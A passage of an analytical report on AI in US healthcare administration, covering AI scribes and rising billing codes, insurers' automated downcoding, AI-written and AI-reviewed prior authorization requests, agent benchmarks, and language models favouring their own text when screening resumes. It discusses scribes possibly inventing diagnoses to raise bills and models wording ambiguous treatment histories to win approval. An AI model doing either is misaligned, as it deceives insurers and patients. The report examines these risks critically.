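In a doctor's office, recording the one symptom adds $40.42, or 42%, to the payment. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that Medicare's multiplier falls to $32.63 on 1 January 2027. If the RVUs stay the same, the added payment would drop to about $39.50. *Medicare Physician Payments* (KFF, 2026) attributes most of the cut to the end of a temporary 2.5% increase that Congress passed for 2026. The cut is not a response to AI. Private insurers negotiate their own rates with doctors.

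*Coding intensity* is how severe or complex a given set of visits appears from its billing codes. It rises when doctors bill more of those visits at level 4, whether or not level 4 is correct.

### What changed when doctors adopted scribes

The best-controlled evidence comes from UCSF. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across about 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The study took the change in adopters' billing after they began using a scribe and subtracted the change among the other physicians over the same period, to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new price list.

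In this comparison, adopting a scribe was associated with 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at 2025 Medicare rates, and 0.80 more visits a week. UCSF's summary puts these increases at 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits. Billing per visit therefore rose by about 3% (1.058 / 1.028 = 1.029), so extra visits account for roughly half of the additional billing. This split is approximate because the confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week. Holmgren and colleagues estimate the increase per visit at 0.04 RVUs. At 2025 values, moving about one visit in 25 from level 3 to level 4 would produce the same increase.

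The researchers work for the health system that bought the scribes and collects the revenue, though they acknowledge that they can't tell accurate coding from upcoding, which is billing at a higher level than the visit justifies. Physicians also chose whether to use the scribes, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the data don't show.

Insurers denied the same proportion of claims in both groups. In its summary, UCSF interprets this as a sign that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards, but an insurer that pays based on the claim alone has not checked the note. The denial rate may also leave out claims that insurers paid at a lower level, and the data end six months before the best-known programme of automatic cuts began.

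Companies that sell scribes advertise much larger gains. Ambience claims an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. Abridge reports that Riverside, a Virginia health system, billed 11% more RVUs for physicians' work. Vendors choose which customers to write about, so these results are probably better than typical.

People can also repeat a vendor's figure without saying that it came from the vendor. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) on a workshop with hospitals, insurers and technology companies, says that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month after it deployed a scribe. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. A footnote cites a report that the scribe company Suki distributes about its own product. By October, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) attributed the figure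 to PHTI. A reader who saw it in all three places could easily mistake it for three separate findings.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers more hospitals but has a weaker design. The company, which sells healthcare data and analysis, chose six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes and counted their billing codes from 2018 to 2024. The share of established patients' visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose in all six, by 7.4 to 11.8 percentage points. For new patients, the share rose by 13.5 to 19.5 points and reached 80% at one system.

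Trilliant had no comparison group, and most of the period came before LLM-based scribes were common. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a billing level, giving less weight to the recorded history and examination and more to medical decisions or time. An earlier Trilliant analysis, using data not selected for scribe use, suggests how much of the change might have happened anyway. In that data, the share of physician-office visits billed as 99214 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

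Trilliant concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. But software that suggests the highest billing level a note could support would push bills up wherever hospitals installed it, without anyone conspiring. Trilliant itself says that some vendors have undoubtedly promoted their coding products as a way to maximise payment.

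### Anaemia codes after childbirth

For a hospital stay, by contrast, an insurer usually pays one amount, which depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group and can rise if the claim lists a complication or a second illness. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, looked for changes in these extra diagnoses between April 2022 and March 2025. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The insurers pay these claims, so they have an interest in showing that hospitals overcharge.

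At the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew most, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest. Some of the difference in growth was inevitable because the researchers picked the first group for its growth. Those hospitals also started from a lower share.

The researchers' more telling evidence comes from comparing how often hospitals coded anaemia from blood loss after childbirth with how often they gave transfusions, a common treatment.

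| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by more than 30%: anaemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Same hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

About half of the 8.3-point rise would have been enough to bring the fast-growing hospitals level with the others. That half may reflect real cases they had been missing, but catching up can't explain the rest. Transfusions are an imperfect check, though, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, which the analysis did not count.

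One insurer then had an obstetrician help audit charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the most direct evidence that a hospital inflated severity, because the auditors compared the codes with the charts. But this hospital system is one of the most extreme in the country, and Wennberg and colleagues don't say how many charts the auditors read or whether the hospital used AI.

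The analysis does not observe AI use at any hospital. It infers a connection from the timing, surveys, and press releases by vendors and their customers. Other changes could produce the same jump. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, from a trade publication for medical coders, points out that documentation staff often find anaemia from blood loss when they review maternity charts, which not all hospitals have them do. A hospital that started such reviews could record many more cases without AI. Wennberg and colleagues also cite research showing that hospital severity codes rose between 2012 and 2019, before any of these products used LLMs.

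Insurers' estimates of the total depend on which claims they count. In March 2026, Blue Health Intelligence attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years, most of it outpatient, to AI-enabled coding (Healthcare Financial Management Association [HFMA], 2026). In September, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association released an estimate of $942 million for 2023 to 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). The association noted that software can find many such diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, from a single laboratory value.

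Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that some of the increase may be correct coding but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The software's makers say it corrects years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

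### Three explanations for the rise

Fuller notes would raise bills without any dishonesty if doctors used to leave things out. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe such under-coding as common because busy clinicians omit long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. They cite a Texas oncology practice where the diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. Correcting under-coding would produce such an increase, but so would a scribe that added marginal diagnoses.

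Another possibility is that patients receive more care. The extra visits at UCSF are an example, and a doctor who no longer types during a visit might also deal with one more problem. Hospitals also say their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. However, hospitals calculate this index from the same diagnosis groups that insurers dispute, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

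The remaining explanation is inflated severity, where the provider bills for more than the visit or stay involved. The maternity audit supports this explanation for one hospital system. There is no comparable evidence for office visits, because neither UCSF nor Trilliant compared notes with what happened during the visit.

Researchers could separate the three by recording visits. Suppose a health system recorded all its doctors' visits, with patients' consent, and gave a scribe to a random half of the doctors. Independent coders would choose a level from each recording, without knowing which doctors had a scribe, and the researchers would compare that level with the one on the bill.

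| If the rise comes from | Level judged from the recording | Level on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected under-coding | Same with and without a scribe | Too low without a scribe, about right with one |
| More care per visit | Higher with a scribe | About right in both groups |
| Inflated severity | Same with and without a scribe | About right without a scribe, too high with one |

The coders would also need test results and the rest of the chart, which a recording leaves out. Doctors who know the scribe writes down what they say may name more conditions aloud, which could look like more care. For hospital diagnoses such as anaemia, blood results would be a better check than a recording.

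Holmgren and colleagues call for randomised research, and Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend random audits that compare audio with signed notes. Trilliant argues that insurers could settle the matter now because scribes create a digital record of every visit. But GAO found that some products delete both the recording and the transcript, which leaves only the disputed note.

Even if every code proved accurate, a dispute about money would remain. PHTI points out that payment rates were set when doctors recorded less, so fuller records can raise spending even if care doesn't change. The insurers and hospitals at its workshop generally supported adjusting prices in response.

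### Insurers' automatic cuts

*Downcoding* means that an insurer pays a claim at a lower level than the one billed. The best-documented example is Cigna's policy R49, which took effect on 1 October 2025. The Indiana State Medical Association's *Cigna launches new reimbursement policy* explains that R49 covers level 4 and 5 office visits and the two highest levels of outpatient consultation, and lets Cigna cut the payment by one level. At the Medicare rates above, a cut from level 4 to level 3 would cost an office $40.42.

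To decide which payments to cut, Cigna first looks for doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers for routine services, according to Murphy, in *Cigna auto-downgrade of high E/M levels a troubling start*. It then checks whether the main diagnosis and other details on the claim fit the level, as Cantrell (2025) describes in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*. A doctor who disagrees can send in the note, and Cigna restores the payment if it finds that the note supports the original level. Cigna expected the policy to affect only about 3% of the doctors who regularly bill levels 4 and 5, according to *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*, a notice from the American College of Radiology.

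Doctors' groups object that a diagnosis code doesn't reliably show how difficult a visit was. The American College of Rheumatology told Cigna that its members' patients often have several conditions and take demanding drugs, so a high share of high-level visits is normal. The invented patient's visit might look routine if the claim listed only high blood pressure, even if the doctor had spent most of it on her breathlessness.

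Other insurers followed or already had similar programmes. In a letter reproduced by AAOS, the orthopaedic surgeons' academy, physician groups told federal officials about reports of the same practice at Aetna, Anthem, Humana and a Centene plan. Resistance has had some effect. Cantrell notes that Cigna paused its policy in California after the state medical association asked regulators whether it was legal, and PHTI reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn policies. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

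A fact sheet from the American Hospital Association makes the broader complaint that insurers' automated programmes often cut payments without reviewing the medical record, force hospitals into costly appeals and then frequently reverse the cut. It gives no figures for how often insurers skip the review or reverse the cut. The association represents the hospitals that lose the money, but Cigna's published policy supports its main point, at least for the initial cut.

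It also accuses insurers of wanting patients to look sick or healthy depending on who pays. Under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run Medicare plans, the government pays an insurer more for members with more recorded illnesses. A scribe that captures an extra diagnosis can therefore raise the insurer's income. Riverside's notes listed 14% more of the diagnoses that count towards these payments, according to the vendor Abridge. The fact sheet cites an official 2025 estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

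Insurers are building the expected cost into their forecasts. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy PwC of actuaries at 27 health plans. Nearly 70% put AI documentation and coding among the top three causes of rising costs for 2027, and about one in five put it first. The actuaries work for insurers. PwC also ranked causes by how far they depart from past trends, and wages, supplies and greater use of care account for more of the expected 9% rise in employers' medical costs.

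### What the software judges

Accounts differ on what Cigna examines before it cuts a claim. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky write that the insurer cuts claims unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level, which suggests that a person or model reads the note. But the policy's test, as quoted in an American Medical Association (2025) letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy, refers to "encounter criteria on the claim". Cigna considers the note only when the doctor contests the cut.

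So the initial cut resembles a statistical rule applied to a code more than one model judging another model's text. The scribe's wording can't affect that cut, and the rule can't distinguish an invented symptom from a real one or reward a careful note. A practice could still write strategically to avoid cuts, but it would do so through the codes, since listing a serious diagnosis first on the claim would help more than improving the note's prose.

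Some insurers' programmes may also process the note itself. PHTI describes algorithms that look for codes inconsistent with the clinical documentation, which would require comparing the codes with the note. It adds that the methods vary and that insurers have not documented them well.

On the hospital's side, one model does read another model's note. Wennberg and colleagues describe how an AI scribe drafts the note and coding software then scans it, along with laboratory results and older entries, and proposes more diagnoses to bill. In a late-2024 survey they cite, 60% of 43 nonprofit health systems were testing or using scribes, and 45% were doing the same with autonomous coding. The hospital buys both products and benefits when they find something to add. If the scribe invents a condition, the coding software can turn it into a charge unless a person checks it against something other than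 the note. The American Hospital Association says human validation remains essential.

Downcoding does nothing to correct such an error. The insurer pays less, but the false diagnosis stays in the chart.

### Cuts that reach practices without AI

Comparing practices with their peers works only while most peers code the old way. If nearly every practice in an area adopts a scribe and bills 10% more visits at level 4, none of them stands out. An insurer that wants to recover the money then has to lower rates generally, including for practices that changed nothing.

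Suppose an insurer pays two practices at 2026 Medicare prices. Each practice has 1,000 visits a year with that insurer and bills 300 at level 4 and 700 at level 3. One adopts an AI scribe and starts billing 450 at level 4. The insurer then cuts all its rates by 2.75%, just enough to return its total spending to what it was before.

| | Before the scribe | After the scribe | After the rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
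| Practice with a scribe | $107,316 | $113,379 | $110,264 |
| Practice without one | $107,316 | $107,316 | $104,368 |
| Insurer's total | $214,632 | $220,695 | $214,632 |

The practice with the scribe keeps about half of its gain at the expense of the other practice, which loses $2,948. This happens whether the extra level 4 visits were coded accurately or inflated. If they were coded accurately, and both practices had been under-coding, the practice without the scribe is now paid even less for work it was already undercharging for.

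Dai, Kvedar and Polsky expect this to hurt late adopters, who miss the temporary gain and then work under the lower rates. Small practices and clinics for poorer patients may adopt late because of the cost or because they fear breaking billing rules. PHTI also says providers without these products tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, although the federal data it cites cover hospitals' use of predictive AI, not scribes. Automatic downcoding can add to the burden, since a practice with few staff has less time to appeal a $40 cut.

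A more targeted cut would protect some of them. PHTI suggests adjusting prices for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where coding intensity suddenly increases. This would not affect the second practice in the example, but it would penalise the first for a rise that might only have corrected years of under-coding, unless the insurer compared a sample of the practice's notes with the visits.

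## Treatment requests drafted by AI and reviewed by AI

Prior authorization depends much more on prose than Cigna's automatic cuts do. A medical practice has to explain to the insurer why a patient needs a treatment, and one model may now write that explanation for another to read.

### From the order to the appeal

After a doctor orders a drug, a scan or a procedure, staff check whether the patient's insurer must approve it first, which can be hard to find out. According to PHTI, four large US insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes need it at all four. If approval is needed, the practice sends the insurer the relevant codes, extracts from the chart and often a letter arguing that the treatment is medically necessary.

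The insurer compares the request with its coverage policy and can approve a clear match at once. Otherwise, a nurse and then a physician may review it, ask for more documents or discuss it with the doctor in a peer-to-peer call. If the insurer denies the request, the practice can correct and resubmit it, or appeal. Since 1 January, most public-sector plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days (Undark, 2026).

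Medical practices use models to pull facts from the chart, fill in forms and draft letters and appeals. Insurers use models to sort requests by complexity, compare each one with the policy and summarise the file for a reviewer. Most requests do not yet pass through a model on both sides, since PHTI reports that only 40% of these transactions are automated at all and most of the rest go by phone or fax.

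### One request, sent twice

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis needs a biologic, an expensive drug that her insurer covers only after two older drugs have failed. Insurers call this rule *step therapy*. She took hydroxychloroquine for six months at a previous clinic, then methotrexate for 18 months at her current one, and neither gave her enough relief.

A model drafts the letter from her current clinic's notes, which mention only methotrexate. The insurer's model finds one failed drug, but the policy requires two, and a reviewer denies the request. The practice's model then searches her older records, finds the hydroxychloroquine and writes a second letter with the dose, the dates and the result. The insurer approves it.

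The first denial was correct based on what the letter said, but the patient did qualify for the drug. The denial made her wait longer for it. PHTI cites a 2024 estimate that each submission cycle costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30, so her two cycles cost them $120–160 in total.

If she had instead stopped hydroxychloroquine after two weeks because she ran out and never refilled the prescription, a model with access to the rule might write that she "tried hydroxychloroquine without adequate benefit". That is arguably true and could get the request approved, even though she didn't take the drug long enough to show whether it worked.

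### How well models write the letters

Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, invented 45 patients across five specialties and had three models each write a letter for every patient, 135 in all. The prompt gave the diagnosis, the requested treatment and the full history of earlier treatments. It left out the insurer's criteria because a practice's software often doesn't have them. The scoring rubric had six items worth up to two points each, including clinical accuracy, a list of every earlier treatment, and an answer to the insurer's likely objection.

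| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 11.69 | 11.98 | 11.82 |
| Full marks for anticipating a step therapy denial | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Letters with billing codes for the treatment | 0 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Letters saying how long the approval should last | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

All three models averaged above 97%. The rubric did not cover the administrative details in the last two rows, and two thirds of the letters lacked the billing codes that many insurers need to process a request. A practice's software usually holds those codes and could add them without a language model.

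The scores are probably somewhat too high. Software did the first round of scoring by matching text, and a manual audit then made 62 corrections, all upward. The audit looked for credit the software had missed but did not systematically look for credit it had given wrongly.

Awan and Raza detected no clinical hallucinations, meaning invented drugs, test values or trials. But they checked only five letters by hand in detail, and the prompt supplied every clinical fact the models needed. A model working from the arthritis patient's incomplete chart would be more likely to invent missing facts. Above all, no insurer decided any of these requests, so the study can't show whether a letter with a high score gets approved.

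### When anticipating a denial is fair

Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed the insurers' likely objections in nearly every letter without having seen their criteria, presumably because its training data included text about insurers' rules. GPT-4o did worse. Every letter in the study got full marks for listing earlier treatments, but in half of the step therapy cases GPT-4o did not tie that history properly to the insurer's rule. All three models made the same mistake with a patient who needed injections for arthritic knees.

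So the criterion mostly measured framing. When the facts are clear, framing helps a hurried reviewer see at once that the patient meets the rule, and it may prevent a needless denial. It becomes strategic writing when the facts are ambiguous and the letter uses the policy's own words to settle the ambiguity. A reviewer learns little from "failed two drugs" but can apply the rule to "took 400 mg daily for two weeks and did not refill the prescription," even though the result will probably be a denial.

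The invented patients had clear histories, with a dose, duration and outcome for each earlier treatment, so the study doesn't show what models do when a history is unclear. Awan and Raza acknowledge that the same abilities could produce misleading requests. They rely on the physician's review to prevent this, but the physician also wants the request approved.

### Automated back-and-forth

At PHTI's workshop in January 2026, several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about each request. One healthcare provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." These accounts come from people who work with the systems, but the workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, and PHTI gives no count of the messages. PHTI says there is no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of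 the AI is included.

A process can easily become more expensive even if each step gets cheaper. If AI halved the cost of each cycle, doubling the number of cycles would cancel the saving.

Some extra traffic would still be worthwhile, because first decisions are often unreliable. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In private Medicare Advantage plans, 12% of denials are appealed, and 82% of those appeals succeed. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 100 denials, 12 appeals and about 10 reversals. The other 88 denials would stand without an appeal.

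If those 88 denials were as weak as the ones people appealed, about 82 of the 100 would be reversible, but if all 88 were sound, only 10 would be. The true number is probably in between, since people tend to appeal when they expect to win. An appeal may succeed because it adds a missing fact, as the arthritis patient's second letter did, and not because the insurer misread the first request. But the patient goes without treatment in either case, and a model that makes appeals easy could help many people who now give up.

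### What models learn from past denials

The untested denials can also cause problems when an insurer trains a tool on its past decisions, because all 88 count as correct answers. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) raises this concern in summarising a January *Health Affairs* article by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues. A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed has a related flaw, because its predictions depend on the insurer's past behaviour. If an insurer rejected nearly every appeal for a certain drug, the tool would predict that new ones would fail, and practices that trusted it would stop filing them.

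Mello and colleagues see benefits to using AI in this process. Insurers approve most requests, so a model could approve the clear ones immediately and leave people more time for the rest. Models can also make requests more complete and help with appeals. The greater danger is in denials. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review each denial, but an AI tool may have chosen the evidence and written the summary that the professional reads. The reviewer then starts with an idea of the right answer, much as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did when they saw a wrong rating.

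They therefore want insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. They accept that this would give up some of the time saved. They also report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so a practice often can't tell whether a person or a model reviewed its letter.

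They draw on insurer surveys, vendors' marketing and their own assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals. They explain how AI could increase wrongful denials but don't measure how often it has, and they acknowledge that concrete evidence is scarce.

### Medicare's trial

A federal pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), has since produced some data. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. WISeR now requires it in six states for 41 types of service, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Private contractors, most of them technology firms, review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

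Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, poor quality scores reduce a contractor's pay, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The last safeguard depends on patients appealing, which few do in Medicare Advantage. If patients appealed and won at the same rates here, contractors would keep their payment for about nine denials in ten.

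Researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Brown compared the six states with the rest of the country, using health records from the two years before the pilot and its first six months. Steroid injections for back pain, the most common service in the pilot, fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and other targeted services fell about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that the government had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests the approval requirement caused the drop.

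The effect also shrank between the first and second quarters, from about 21% to 9% for injections and from 21% to 18% for the other services. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly. They may have learned to send the documents that show a patient qualifies, or learned what to write, but we can't tell which from the study.

Some of the early drop may also have been treatment that patients received later. In letters that Hanson describes, Medicare officials confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials. One contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. According to an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The contractors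 that replied in the released records mostly blamed a rushed start.

The researchers don't know whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary. The results also don't isolate the effect of AI, because they compare prior authorization with almost none. Human reviewers who applied the same rules might have cut use just as much.

### Agents that handle the whole case

In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take a case from start to finish, which involves more than writing a good letter. They simulated the software of a medical practice and an insurer and gave the agents a handbook of 1,290 documents on policies and procedures. The 75 tasks covered requests for approval, insurers' reviews and care coordination. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement.

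The best agent completed 28.0% of all tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on requests for approval, at 29.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on insurers' reviews, at 41.3%.

Chen and colleagues then had a GPT-5.5 agent for the practice deal with another for the insurer. On the same 23 tasks, the practice's agent had succeeded 30.4% of the time when it worked alone. With an agent on each side, no case met all the requirements. Most cases stalled before the insurer's medical director reached a decision. Five tasks required a peer-to-peer call, and the agents didn't request one in any of them.

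Invented facts accounted for only 0.8% of failures across the benchmark, which fits the low rate in the letter study. The largest group, 35.4%, involved poor medical or procedural judgment, often by agents that found the right evidence but misapplied the criteria. An insurer that checks only for invented facts would miss most of these failures.

The benchmark shows that two agents can fail together on cases that one of them could sometimes handle alone. It is strict and has no full human comparison, so it isn't evidence that people would do better on the same tasks. The tested models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

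### One system for both sides

Some companies want to avoid the exchange by giving doctor and insurer the same system. Highmark Health, which owns an insurer and a hospital network, is developing one with the scribe company Abridge. It is meant to compare the visit note with the insurer's policy and reach a decision before the patient leaves. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 physical therapy sessions when the guideline supports 12. The system would show that the insurer could approve 12 at once and list what the insurer needs to consider the other six.

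This could have spared the arthritis patient her first denial. The software would alert the doctor that the policy requires two failed drugs, and the doctor would ask her what else she had taken. At the Cleveland Clinic, an Optum system for drug approvals cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%, according to Optum. Fewer appeals don't prove that the decisions were right. PHTI also considers the current projects too narrow to scale yet. In *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2026), Brink calls collaborative systems the only way forward, but he works for XSOLIS, a company in this market.

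The drawback is that the same software could record the visit, prompt the doctor for the missing fact, write it down and treat it as proof. If it transcribed the patient's words incorrectly, or if its prompt led the doctor to describe a two-week trial as a failure, no second system would check the result. Separate systems offer less protection than they seem to, because an insurer's model that reads only the practice's note can detect a contradiction but not a consistent mistake. Detecting that kind of mistake requires information from another source, such as the insurer's record of the prescriptions it has paid for.

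An invented example shows both effects. Of 1,000 patients who request a biologic, 700 meet the two-drug rule, and the insurer approves every letter that includes a statement that the patient meets it. When the criteria are hidden, 80% of letters for qualifying patients and 5% of letters for other patients include that statement. When the criteria are visible, the shares rise to 98% and 15%. A check against prescription records then stops two thirds of the false statements, but it also mistakenly stops 2% of the true ones.

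| Invented scenario | Qualifying patients who get a denial | Other patients who get an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria hidden | 140 | 15 |
| Criteria visible | 14 | 45 |
| Criteria visible, with a check against prescription records | 28 | 15 |

With these figures, showing the criteria leads to far more patients being helped than wrongly approved, and the outside check prevents most of the wrongful approvals. The balance could change with other figures, particularly if the software made false statements much more often. Prescription records are also incomplete, since they show that a patient collected a drug but not whether it worked, and they may omit drugs that an earlier insurer paid for.

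Appeals need the same separation. If the shared software also summarises the case for the physician who hears the appeal, the physician starts from the account that led to the denial. The rule that Mello and colleagues propose for complex requests would have the physician read the original records instead.

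## Resumes screened by the kind of model that wrote them

An employer can seldom look up whether an applicant led a team of twelve, whereas an insurer can compare a treatment request with prescription records. An interviewer could ask the applicant about it, but most applicants never get an interview. Employers therefore rely heavily on how the application describes the candidate when they choose whom to interview.

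If the model that wrote this description also picks the shortlist, its self-preference could affect who gets an interview. Liu and colleagues saw no such effect when a model summarised charts that contained its own text. Unlike summarising, though, screening requires a model to choose between texts. In screening experiments, some models have favoured their own text by wide margins, although researchers disagree about why.

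### An experiment with 2,245 resumes

Xu and colleagues used a public collection of anonymised resumes from LiveCareer, a resume-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations, from teachers to chefs, had written them before generative AI became common. The researchers kept the 2,245 resumes that had a usable summary.

The researchers changed only the summary at the top, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each received every resume without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, all now well behind the leading models.

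Each model then acted as a judge. It received two summaries of the same person, one it had written and one written by either the applicant or another model, and had to pick the stronger candidate by answering "A" or "B". The researchers randomised the order of the summaries. The prompt did not include the rest of the resume or name a job.

### What the 82% measures

After adjusting for quality, Xu and colleagues report that the larger models preferred their own summaries to the applicants' by 67% to 82%. It is easy to take this for the share of comparisons that the model's own text won. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, for instance, write that judges favoured their own resumes "67–82% of the time". The paper defines the figure differently, as a gap between two probabilities:

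self-preference = P(judge picks a summary, if the judge wrote it) − P(judge picks a summary, if someone else wrote it)

The judge must pick one of the two summaries, so the probabilities add up to 100%. A judge with no preference picks its own summary half the time and scores 50 − 50 = 0. A judge that picks its own 75% of the time scores 75 − 25 = 50.

The quality-adjusted figures come from a logistic regression that estimates β, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks its own text when the measured qualities of the two texts are equal. The probability of picking its own text is e^β / (1 + e^β). For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds are e^2.305, or about 10 to 1. GPT-4o would pick its own summary 90.9% of the time and the applicant's 9.1% of the time, a difference of 82 percentage points.

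The range of 67% to 82% is therefore a difference between rates, corresponding to selection rates of about 83% to 91%. Reporting it as a selection rate understates the effect, because a judge that picked its own text 67% of the time would score only 34% on this measure.

### How convincing the quality control is

Models may write better summaries than most applicants, and a judge would then be right to prefer the models' summaries. The regression therefore adjusts for length, tone, grammar and word choice, and for how closely each summary matches the rest of the resume. As a second control, 18 people recruited online each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summary over the applicant's, even when the human raters thought the applicant's was better.

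Neither control fully accounts for differences in content. In one example from the paper's appendix, the applicant's summary mentions an interest in a customer service job and a friendly, outgoing attitude. GPT-4o's summary of the same resume mentions a degree, two languages and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A recruiter with the full resume would find those facts either way. The judge saw only the summaries and had instructions to judge by relevance, skills and experience, so GPT-4o's version was a sensible choice whoever wrote it.

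The human ratings are also few. Three people rated each type of comparison, which gives at most 90 judgments. Yet for one comparison between two models, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 12.9% with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. With so few judgments, the margin should be many times wider.

A further experiment is more convincing. The researchers told each model to polish the applicant's own summary, keeping every fact and adding none, then repeated the comparisons. The table gives the adjusted self-preference in percentage points, calculated from the paper's coefficients, with the matching selection rate in brackets.

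| Judge | Its new summary against the applicant's | Its polished version against the applicant's original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 (91%) | 49 (74%) |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 79 (89%) | 69 (84%) |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 78 (89%) | 47 (73%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 (86%) | 64 (82%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 (83%) | 63 (82%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 28 (64%) | 26 (63%) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −1 (49%) | −6 (47%) |

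GPT-4o's preference fell by 33 points, so the extra facts in its new summaries probably explain a good part of the original 82. But it still picked its own polished version about three times in four. Some models may have broken the rule against new claims. In the paper's sample, the smallest Llama model credited a customer service worker with "driving business growth", which the original summary doesn't mention. GPT-4o's version of the same summary stays close to the applicant's words.

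The experiment doesn't establish whether the judges prefer their own writing or AI writing in general. When they compared their own summaries with another model's, their preference for their own was much weaker and sometimes reversed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own new summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 18.

When the models judged polished summaries, GPT-4o preferred Llama's versions to its own by 25 points and DeepSeek's by 21. Llama and DeepSeek also preferred their own versions to GPT-4o's, so all three judges put GPT-4o's polishing last. An applicant to an employer that screened with GPT-4o would have done better to polish the summary with Llama or DeepSeek. Self-preference can't explain that, but a preference common to all three judges could.

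Much of the 67% to 82% may therefore reflect a preference for AI-written summaries, whichever model wrote them. Testing this would require each judge to compare the applicant's summary with one by a different model, which the researchers did not do.

### A simulated shortlist

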